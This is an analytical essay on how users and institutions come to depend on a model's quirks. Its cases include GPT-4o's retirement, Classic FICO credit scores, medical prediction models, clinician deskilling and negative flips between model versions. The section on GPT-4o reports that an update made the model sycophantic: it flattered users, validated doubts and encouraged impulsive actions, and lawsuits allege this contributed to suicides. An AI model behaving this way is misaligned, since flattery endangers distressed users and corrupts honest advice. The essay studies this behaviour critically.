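The new model, DALL-E 3, accounted for 51% of the gain on its own. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what it could do. The total gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the near-even split is only a rough estimate.

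Knowledge of one model therefore only partly carried over to the other. The longer prompts helped little on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail. But the old prompts worked better on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, so someone who kept their old habits after the upgrade would have missed about half of the improvement but lost nothing. People learned the new habits in less than half an hour.

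The experiment probably makes readjustment look easier than it is, because each participant used only one model and had nothing to unlearn. Jahani and colleagues warn of "behavioral lock-in" among people who tune their methods too closely to one version, but they did not test for it. DALL-E 3 was also more capable, whereas a change in a chatbot's manner might make an old habit useless without offering anything better.

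GPT-4's automatic rewriting of participants' requests cancelled 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details that the participant hadn't asked for or slightly changed the meaning, which is unhelpful when the goal is to copy a particular picture. The rewriting might do less harm to someone who just wants an attractive image. Still, a builder who translates users' requests to save them from relearning could make the new model harder to learn.

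### Four days of flattery

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The last update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI began releasing that update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

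OpenAI thinks several changes in the update did harm only in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement. The users who tried the update before release liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

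OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so many of them could have encountered the new behaviour. But they had only a few days to get used to it, and OpenAI could return them to a version they already knew. The correction was quick and met little resistance, but it did not remove GPT‑4o's older, milder tendency to please, which OpenAI staff had been discussing as a risk for some time.

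### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) reported that losing the older model was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. The day after the launch, according to a statement Willison reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

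The following week OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Few people seem to have left in protest. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that usage had risen since GPT-5's release, according to *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

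OpenAI also set out to give GPT-5 a warmer tone that was still "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as quoted in Search Engine Journal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred its warmth. Their feedback had since shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

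That share is small but hard to interpret. It would mean 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. The model had also stopped being the default six months earlier, so the figure leaves out anyone who liked it but never opened the menu to select it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. Business and education customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI, and the API followed a separate timetable.

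ChatGPT's manner has kept changing since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five updates to the tone or style of its everyday models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, including one that cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI gave more warning of later retirements, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for its reasoning model o3.

### A lost method or a lost companion

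Users who objected to the removal posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked what kind of loss it described.

About 13% of the posts described losing a way of working. These users had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built routines around its output. One, who used the model as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% described losing a companion. One user had given the chatbot a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both figures include the 6% of posts that described both losses. About two thirds described neither.

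A builder can help users who have lost a working method, because they can rebuild it on another model given time and perhaps some instructions. But offering a better model won't replace the companion for someone who believes it existed only in GPT-4o.

Many people also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (28% versus 15%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 52% referred to rights, though that is only 16 posts.

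*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 11% personal support or a shared working history. A post could have two reasons. Only 2.3% of all the posts with interpretable text were mainly about finding an alternative. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how reliably it sorted the reasons, on a sample of 200.

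Neither study can show how ChatGPT users in general felt. People who adjusted to GPT-5 without much trouble had no reason to post under a hashtag that asks OpenAI to keep the old model. The posts also came from only 381 accounts in Lai's sample, and 6,270 in Wu's, with an average of about ten posts each.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 users are deeply attached to it. Half of them post ten times each, while 1% of the other users post once. The attached users, who are 1% of all users, then write 500 of the 599 posts, or 83%.

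The protesters may also have been wrong about what had changed. Many called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had stayed the same. If that is right, users may have missed something more specific, such as GPT-4o's phrasing or the history they associated with it.

### Harm from the same manner

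The warmth that some users wanted back was closely related to behaviour that OpenAI considered dangerous. In its account of the April update, OpenAI said the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns. It had also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not prioritised before.

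In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them, according to the Japanese incident archive 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which summarises an Associated Press report. The archive lists the cases as ongoing.

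Families have continued to sue. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death, and Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the earlier suits, announced three more in October. These are one side's claims, and some of the cases may not concern GPT-4o.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between exposing vulnerable people to GPT-4o, which might agree with them when it shouldn't, and removing a model that other vulnerable people said they relied on. One user in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. OpenAI couldn't easily separate the two groups, since both included people who turned to the chatbot in distress.

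OpenAI did try to limit the risk before it retired GPT-4o for good. Wu notes that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. As a result, people who had fought to keep GPT-4o were sometimes switched to another model in the conversations where they most wanted GPT-4o.

Users may be especially likely to resist a change that makes a chatbot less agreeable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Pleasantries at the start of every answer annoy many users, who would welcome a correction, but people can come to defend a chatbot that makes them feel understood, even if it gives them bad advice.

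### Do people pick up a chatbot's favourite words?

Users may also adopt a chatbot's habits without noticing. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews evidence that this overuse comes from training on human feedback, in which the model learns to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. If so, the overused words and the flattery have a similar origin.

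These words quickly became more common in writing. The same review cites an estimate, based on the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of those from 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds similar but smaller changes in news writing. But a writer can publish text in which a chatbot wrote "delve" without using the word themselves, so text is poor evidence that people's own habits have changed.

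Speech is better evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; later extended to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that appeared to be unscripted conversation. For each word ChatGPT favoured, the researchers found other words whose use had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT's release, and used these to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

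Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education figure could be due to chance. In sports podcasts, the word's use fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

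There are several other possible explanations:

- *Hidden scripts.* Some speakers may have been reading text that a chatbot wrote. The researchers used software to screen out scripted episodes, but it was only about 90% accurate.
- *An existing trend.* ChatGPT might have favoured words that were already becoming fashionable. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier starting dates and found no comparable rise.
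- *Indirect influence.* Speakers may have picked up the words from articles or from other people. The chatbot would still be the source, but the podcasts can't show how many speakers learned the words from using it.

An experiment with 496 people gives more direct evidence that conversation with a chatbot can change word choice. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. However, people copy each other's words to a similar extent, and the experiment followed participants for only minutes, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

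*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also studied unscripted speech, leaves open whether the rise in these words reflects a change in people's language or only their use of the tools. The experiment makes some influence on people's language likely, but how large that influence is outside the laboratory is uncertain.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below it in a general sample. Newer OpenAI models had largely stopped overusing the word, and many people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think both changes contributed to the fall. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than expected.

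Retraining removes a chatbot's favourite word more slowly when human writers have picked it up. Speakers seem to have overcorrected for "delve", and if writers do the same, retraining on their text would remove the word faster. There is no sign that anyone's attachment to the word made it harder for OpenAI to remove.

### A correction six months late

GPT-4o comes closer to meeting the four conditions for lock-in than the other cases of deployed AI so far. Its excessive agreeableness was a quirk that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Users had built working routines around the model's manner and, in some cases, what they experienced as relationships with it. The evidence is mixed on how disruptive it is to undo this. Most users had moved to newer models by January 2026, but a small group described a severe loss, and neither study tracked how long it lasted.

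OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o and said that users' objections were the reason, which is unusually direct evidence for the fourth condition. Protest delayed the model's retirement from ChatGPT by 190 days but did not prevent it. The delay was shorter for most people, because GPT-5 became the default for everyone in August 2025 and only paying users could switch back.

The removal was also not purely a correction, since OpenAI withdrew several other models at the same time and said in 2026 that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Many of the protesters would deny that a better alternative existed. That is a reasonable view about warmth, which is largely a matter of taste, but a model that encourages a distressed person's false beliefs is worse by almost any standard.

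The protest succeeded only the first time, even though Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026. By then few people were choosing the model, and its successors offered some of its warmth as a setting. The lawsuits had given OpenAI another reason to retire GPT-4o, although the company did not mention them in its announcement.

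## How do workplaces come to depend on a particular model?

Users' protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months. A much older predictive model has remained in use in American mortgage lending for years, despite having approved successors. Companies built its numbers into their prices, contracts and software, and the housing regulator doesn't plan to retire it until September 2028.

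Workplaces can also come to depend on a model in less visible ways. A model's predictions can change the hospital records that would reveal the model's faults, and staff can lose the skill to work without a model.

### How mortgages came to rest on one score

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay, based on their record of debts and payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and sell investors securities backed by those mortgages, so lenders who want to sell a loan to either company have to follow its rules.

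In the early 1990s, Freddie Mac compared borrowers' credit scores with how their mortgages had turned out and found that the scores predicted repayment well. In July 1995 it asked lenders to start using them, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Fannie Mae then told lenders they would soon have to supply borrowers' names and Social Security numbers so it could look up the scores itself. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that lenders had no real alternative. FICO, the company behind the score, says lenders had already made it the industry standard, though it has an interest in saying so. Whoever made it the standard, lenders could no longer choose a different score for loans they wanted to sell to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae.

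According to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), the requirement has been in place for nearly 30 years. "Classic FICO" is three versions of the score, one for each national credit bureau. By the end of 2017, the two companies had used these versions for more than 12 years.

### What the newer scores offered

Classic FICO counts a debt that went to a collection agency against the borrower even after the borrower has paid it. According to FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017), newer scores ignore such debts once paid, treat medical debts more leniently, and count rent payments in the few cases where landlords report them. (FHFA is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the two companies and now operates as US Federal Housing.)

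FHFA eventually approved two successors, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, the latter from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Freddie Mac explained in 2022 that both consider how a borrower has managed accounts over the previous 24 months. Suppose two people each owe $3,000 on their credit cards, but a year ago one owed $6,000 and the other $1,000. Unlike a score based only on current balances, the newer scores can take that difference into account.

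The benefit to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was smaller than this suggests. When they tested two earlier candidates, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, FHFA concluded that switching would bring "only marginal benefits". The companies' own underwriting software, which also used facts such as income and assets, predicted defaults better than any of the scores alone. Those tests did not cover the two scores FHFA later approved, but the companies say their software now also uses payment trends and rent. Borrowers might therefore notice the change of score more than the companies do, because the score also affects fees and eligibility.

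### Who had to change what

FHFA's 2017 document lists the work that a new score would create.

| Party | What it would have to change |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Underwriting software, eligibility rules, fee tables, reports to investors |
| Firms that merge reports from the three bureaus | Software that sends the merged data to lenders |
| Lenders | Policies and underwriting systems, and perhaps a second process for loans they don't sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
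| Mortgage insurers | Pricing models and premium tables, with new filings to each state's insurance regulator |
| Investors | Models of default and early repayment |

A simple conversion between scores would have avoided much of this work, but none exists. All the scores run from 300 to 850, yet a 620 on one may not mean the same risk as a 620 on another. FHFA said that adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't fix this, because the models rank borrowers in a different order. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes a mortgage executive whose company has seen borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A loan originator in the same article says that people with long credit histories, like her, tend to score lower on VantageScore, so adding the executive's 66-point difference to every Classic FICO score would make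 the conversion less accurate for her.

In 2017, FHFA expected Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to need 12 to 18 months to adopt a new credit score, starting only after they finished another large project in 2019. Other companies told FHFA they would need at least 12 to 24 months. In *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), FHFA expected the industry to take up to 24 months to complete the change after the agency approved a new score.

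The cost in money is much less clear. FHFA warned in 2017 that the transition might make borrowing more expensive, and asked companies for estimates, but gave no total. It told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that a cost-benefit analysis of its 2019 rule was "not applicable". *Mortgage Industry Revives Criticism of Credit Score Changes* (Hollier, 2025) reports that trade groups were still asking for one in March 2025.

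### A six-year replacement

FHFA and the two companies began work on a replacement in 2014. The agency stopped its review in July 2018 to carry out a new law that required a formal process for approving scores. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) describes most of what followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 and plans to require both for every loan |
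| January 2025 | FHFA abandons its target of late 2025 and sets no new date |
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac open VantageScore 4.0 to a limited group of lenders |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 |
| December 2027 | Planned pilot of FICO 10T |
| September 2028 | Planned general use of FICO 10T and retirement of Classic FICO |

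The last two rows come from a plan that FHFA announced on 24 November 2026 (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). FHFA calls these dates targets and may change them.

By late 2026, lenders could sell loans using either Classic FICO or VantageScore, but not the other new score. Fannie Mae said that 37% of the conventional applications in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore. That figure probably overstates the switch, because lenders can request both scores for an application and then sell the loan using the old one. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) reports resistance among lenders and cites an industry veteran who expects VantageScore to take a long time to become standard.

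Making the new score optional sped up the rollout, since lenders who weren't ready could wait. The first group had only 21 lenders, according to MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*, and the option was open to every approved lender 14 months after FHFA announced it.

But when lenders can choose between two scores, they can submit the higher one and make borrowers look safer than they are. Suppose a group of borrowers all deserve a score of 700, and each of the two models is equally likely to rate a borrower 20 points too high or 20 too low, independently of the other. A lender who always submits the higher score gets 720 three times in four and 680 the rest of the time, an average of 710. Fees calibrated to a single score would then be too low for the risk. In 2017 FHFA considered making each lender commit to one score for a fixed period, such as 12 months. Lenders can now choose a score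 for each loan, and FHFA says only that it will add safeguards as appropriate. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use the same pricing for both scores.

### Was Classic FICO locked in?

Classic FICO has at least one clear quirk, which is that it counts collection debts that borrowers have already paid. FICO dropped this feature from a later score. The second condition, that someone changed something because of the quirk, holds more loosely. Insurers, lenders and investors calibrated their models to scores that include the effect of paid debts, though no insurer designed its premiums around those debts. FHFA's list of changes satisfies the third condition.

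There is also direct evidence for the fourth. FHFA says that it postponed the change in January 2025 "in response to industry feedback". Yet readjustment can explain only part of the delay. If FHFA's estimate of 24 months was about right, the industry could have finished by late 2024, whereas the planned retirement comes 71 months after the approval. Several other things slowed the change:

- *A more complicated plan.* The 2022 plan required both new scores on every loan. Companies had told FHFA in 2017 that using several scores would be harder than replacing one with another.
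- *A contract.* Companies wanted historical scores so that they could rebuild their models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published them for VantageScore 4.0 in July 2024, but agreed terms with FICO for the FICO 10T data only in December 2025.
- *A small benefit.* Since the two companies' software already used much of the extra information, they had less reason to hurry.

The order in which the new scores arrived also doesn't seem to reflect their merits. FICO says FHFA documents show Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both recommended FICO 10T alone, though most of the analysis in those documents is redacted. If FICO is right, the score both companies preferred will reach most lenders two years after its rival.

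Part of the motive for switching credit scores was dissatisfaction with depending on a vendor, which is separate from any concern about quirks. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) presents the new scores as a way to lower costs after years of rising prices.

Classic FICO therefore meets all four conditions, but it was less firmly locked in than its age suggests. No lender could switch alone, which resembles excess inertia, but a regulator could move everyone at once and eventually did. FICO could not end the use of its old score just by releasing a better one, because its customers' rules named the old one. OpenAI could retire GPT-4 despite the work this caused customers, but it might have found that harder if a regulator had written GPT-4 into an industry's rules.

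### A prediction that makes itself true

Everyone knows about the systems that would have to be rebuilt to change a credit score, but a medical prediction model can stay in use because nobody realises it needs changing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows how a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

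Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 1,000 cancer patients, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. It trains a model on their records to predict who will survive the year. The model correctly learns that 50% of the first group and 80% of the second survive. Doctors then decide to withhold radiotherapy from patients whose predicted survival is below 60%, to spare them the side effects. But radiotherapy had been helping the patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them survive without it.

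| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | Deaths among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 50% survive | 80% survive | 350 |
| Result before the model, all treated | 50% survive | 80% survive | 350 |
| Result after the model, only slow-growing treated | 20% survive | 80% survive | 500 |

The new policy causes 150 extra deaths, yet the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.66 to 0.80. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because withholding treatment has made outcomes differ more between patients with better and worse predictions.

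A hospital that compared predictions with results would find that the model had predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. It might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 20% and 80%, exactly matching the records, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment. Retraining again would change nothing, so the harmful model would then be performatively stable.

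Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predictions perfectly match the results both before and after doctors start using it, then in their setting it has not changed the outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. A mismatch could mean either that the model led doctors to withhold useful treatment or that it led them to save patients it had predicted would die.

This route preserves a specific error, the prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours have little chance. But the error is no longer confined to one model, because a replacement from another company would learn it too if the hospital trained it on the same recent records.

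As with the employer's rejected applicants, the obstacle is missing information, not the difficulty of readjusting. Doctors could resume radiotherapy at once if they knew that it worked. They could learn this from the older records or a randomised trial, but first someone has to suspect that the model is wrong.

### Retraining after a model has saved lives

Retraining can also worsen a model that helps patients. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using records of about 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

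In one scenario, a model predicts which patients are likely to die, doctors give those patients extra care, and some of them survive. The new records then include patients who had alarming test results but lived. A model retrained on these records underestimates how dangerous such results are without the extra care.

The researchers set the models to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. After a single round of retraining, specificity fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on assumptions such as how often doctors followed the warnings. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a fall in specificity from 80% to 60% would double the false alarms from 180 to 360.

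One model can also interfere with another. When the researchers trained a mortality model after doctors started using a model that predicts acute kidney injury, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When doctors used both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These results are simulated, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much it will help. Even so, a hospital that wants to remove a quirk by retraining may reasonably prefer to keep the old model, because its own successful treatment has distorted the data it would have to use. Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. The people who retrain the model can then at least allow for the extra care, though they still can't see what would have happened without it.

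### Can doctors still work without the model?

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI system might switch the system off while the builder fixes it. That is safe only if the staff can do the job as well as they did before they had the system. A study from Poland gives some reason to doubt that they can.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the patient's bowel. Once they had it, doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

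| Period | AI tool | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | Not used | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after introduction | Not used | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after introduction | Used | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A hospital that suspended its tool for 300 examinations would find adenomas in about 67 patients at the new rate, compared with 85 at the old rate.

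Budzyń and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that doctors had become less skilled or attentive when working alone. But the study was observational and didn't include centres that never adopted the tool for comparison, so other changes over those months could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture.

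The third row of the table adds to the doubt because it shows that, even with the tool, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced. That difference could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if heavier workloads or a change in patients had lowered detection both with and without the tool.

The speed of the decline is also surprising. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a tool that prompted them. If so, they might recover quickly, but the study did not follow them after a complete withdrawal of the tool.

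*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when such effects last. In the model, a person who solves problems alone builds up a range of methods, while AI assistance narrows their attention to the method it suggests. The narrowing is strongest in people who have few methods of their own, and it fades once the assistance stops.

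Suppose working alone closes half of the remaining gap in a learner's range each week, while the narrowing fades by half every two weeks. Two learners each spend four weeks with help and four without. At the end, the learner who had help first has four times as much narrowing left as the one who had it last. If the narrowing faded faster than the range grew, the learner who had help last would have more left.

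Battu has no data and writes about solving open-ended problems, which is quite different from spotting growths on a screen. Taken at face value, the theory predicts little harm to veterans like the Polish doctors and more to trainees who have AI help from their first day. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same help, one from the start and the other after a period of independent work, and then taking it away from both.

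When workers lose skills because they rely on a model, their workplace mostly comes to depend on having some model rather than a particular one. A hospital whose doctors rely on one detection tool can switch to a competitor's without ever leaving them unassisted, so their lost skill does little to make the first tool's quirks harder to correct. It makes correction harder when no replacement is ready, or when every product on the market has the same fault.

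People who learn a job from a model could also learn its quirks. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which junior radiologists train on scans annotated by an AI system while their senior colleagues get out of practice. Both groups become less likely to catch what the system misses, and the system then learns from their confirmations of its own suggestions. In such a hospital, a blind spot could survive a change of supplier, because the doctors checking the new system would share the old system's blind spot.

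## Can a builder correct a quirk without breaking what depends on it?

Doctors who have used a model for a year may know roughly where it goes wrong and double-check those cases. If the builder releases a more accurate version that makes different mistakes, the doctors will double-check the wrong cases. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The next version is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so some of them may get the wrong care.

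### A better assistant and lower earnings

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers judged 150 box-like objects with help from an AI assistant called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or get a perfect one and earn nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

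Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update added no new kinds of mistake (for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares), and workers did better than those whose Marvin never changed. In another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly, and workers did worse than those with the old, less accurate Marvin until they learned the new pattern.

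An update that reduces Marvin's errors can still wipe out most of a worker's earnings. Suppose she knows which 20 objects in every 100 the old Marvin gets wrong. She accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. If the new Marvin gets only 15 objects wrong, but all 15 are among the 80 she still accepts, she earns $2.60 from the right answers and loses $2.40 on the wrong ones, which leaves 20 cents. If the 15 mistakes are all among the 20 objects she already avoids, she still earns $3.20, and can earn $3.40 by learning which five are now safe to accept.

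The experiment was designed to penalize mistakes heavily, and few real updates would shift all of a system's errors to different cases. But the workers found out immediately whether each answer was right. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, so relearning where the system errs could take much longer.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term *negative flip* for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 cases:

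| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The negative flip rate is 4% and the positive flip rate is 7%, so the net gain is 3 points. Of the new model's 70 mistakes, 40 are new. Someone who had learned to check exactly the 100 cases the old model got wrong would have missed no mistakes before the update, but would miss 40 after it.

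Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, happen even when overall accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5% of pictures. A builder who retrains a model from scratch to remove one small quirk may cause many unrelated changes.

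Yan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, say that companies update trained models only sporadically because an updated model might make new mistakes that break the software that processes its output. They give no figures, but if they are right, dependence on a model's behaviour was delaying corrections in general.

### Flips between recent language models

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for flips between three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as improved or worsened only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

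| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
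| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update, including the four that raised the average, made the answers to some questions reliably worse. The shares of questions affected are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' answers were often inconsistent, and easier tests would show fewer changes.

The last row mostly reflects a change in format. The instructions test has a strict score and a loose one, which ignores certain surface differences in layout. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. A person reading the answers might not have noticed, but a program that needed the exact layout would have failed more often.

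A model's answers to individual questions can also change a lot between versions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of Llama and Qwen, two models whose weights anyone can download. Most questions showed no reliable change. Among those that did, the typical shift was 5 answers in 10 for Llama and 9 in 10 for Qwen. A customer who asks each question once can easily miss such shifts. Xu and Wu cite earlier work in which asking once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had really changed.

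### Training a new model to keep the old one's successes

A builder can reduce negative flips during training. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model is. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise

L + λD

where D is the new model's loss on only those cases that the old model got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of these cases counts twice. They tried this on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. A moderate λ prevented some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy, while a large one could make the model noticeably less accurate.

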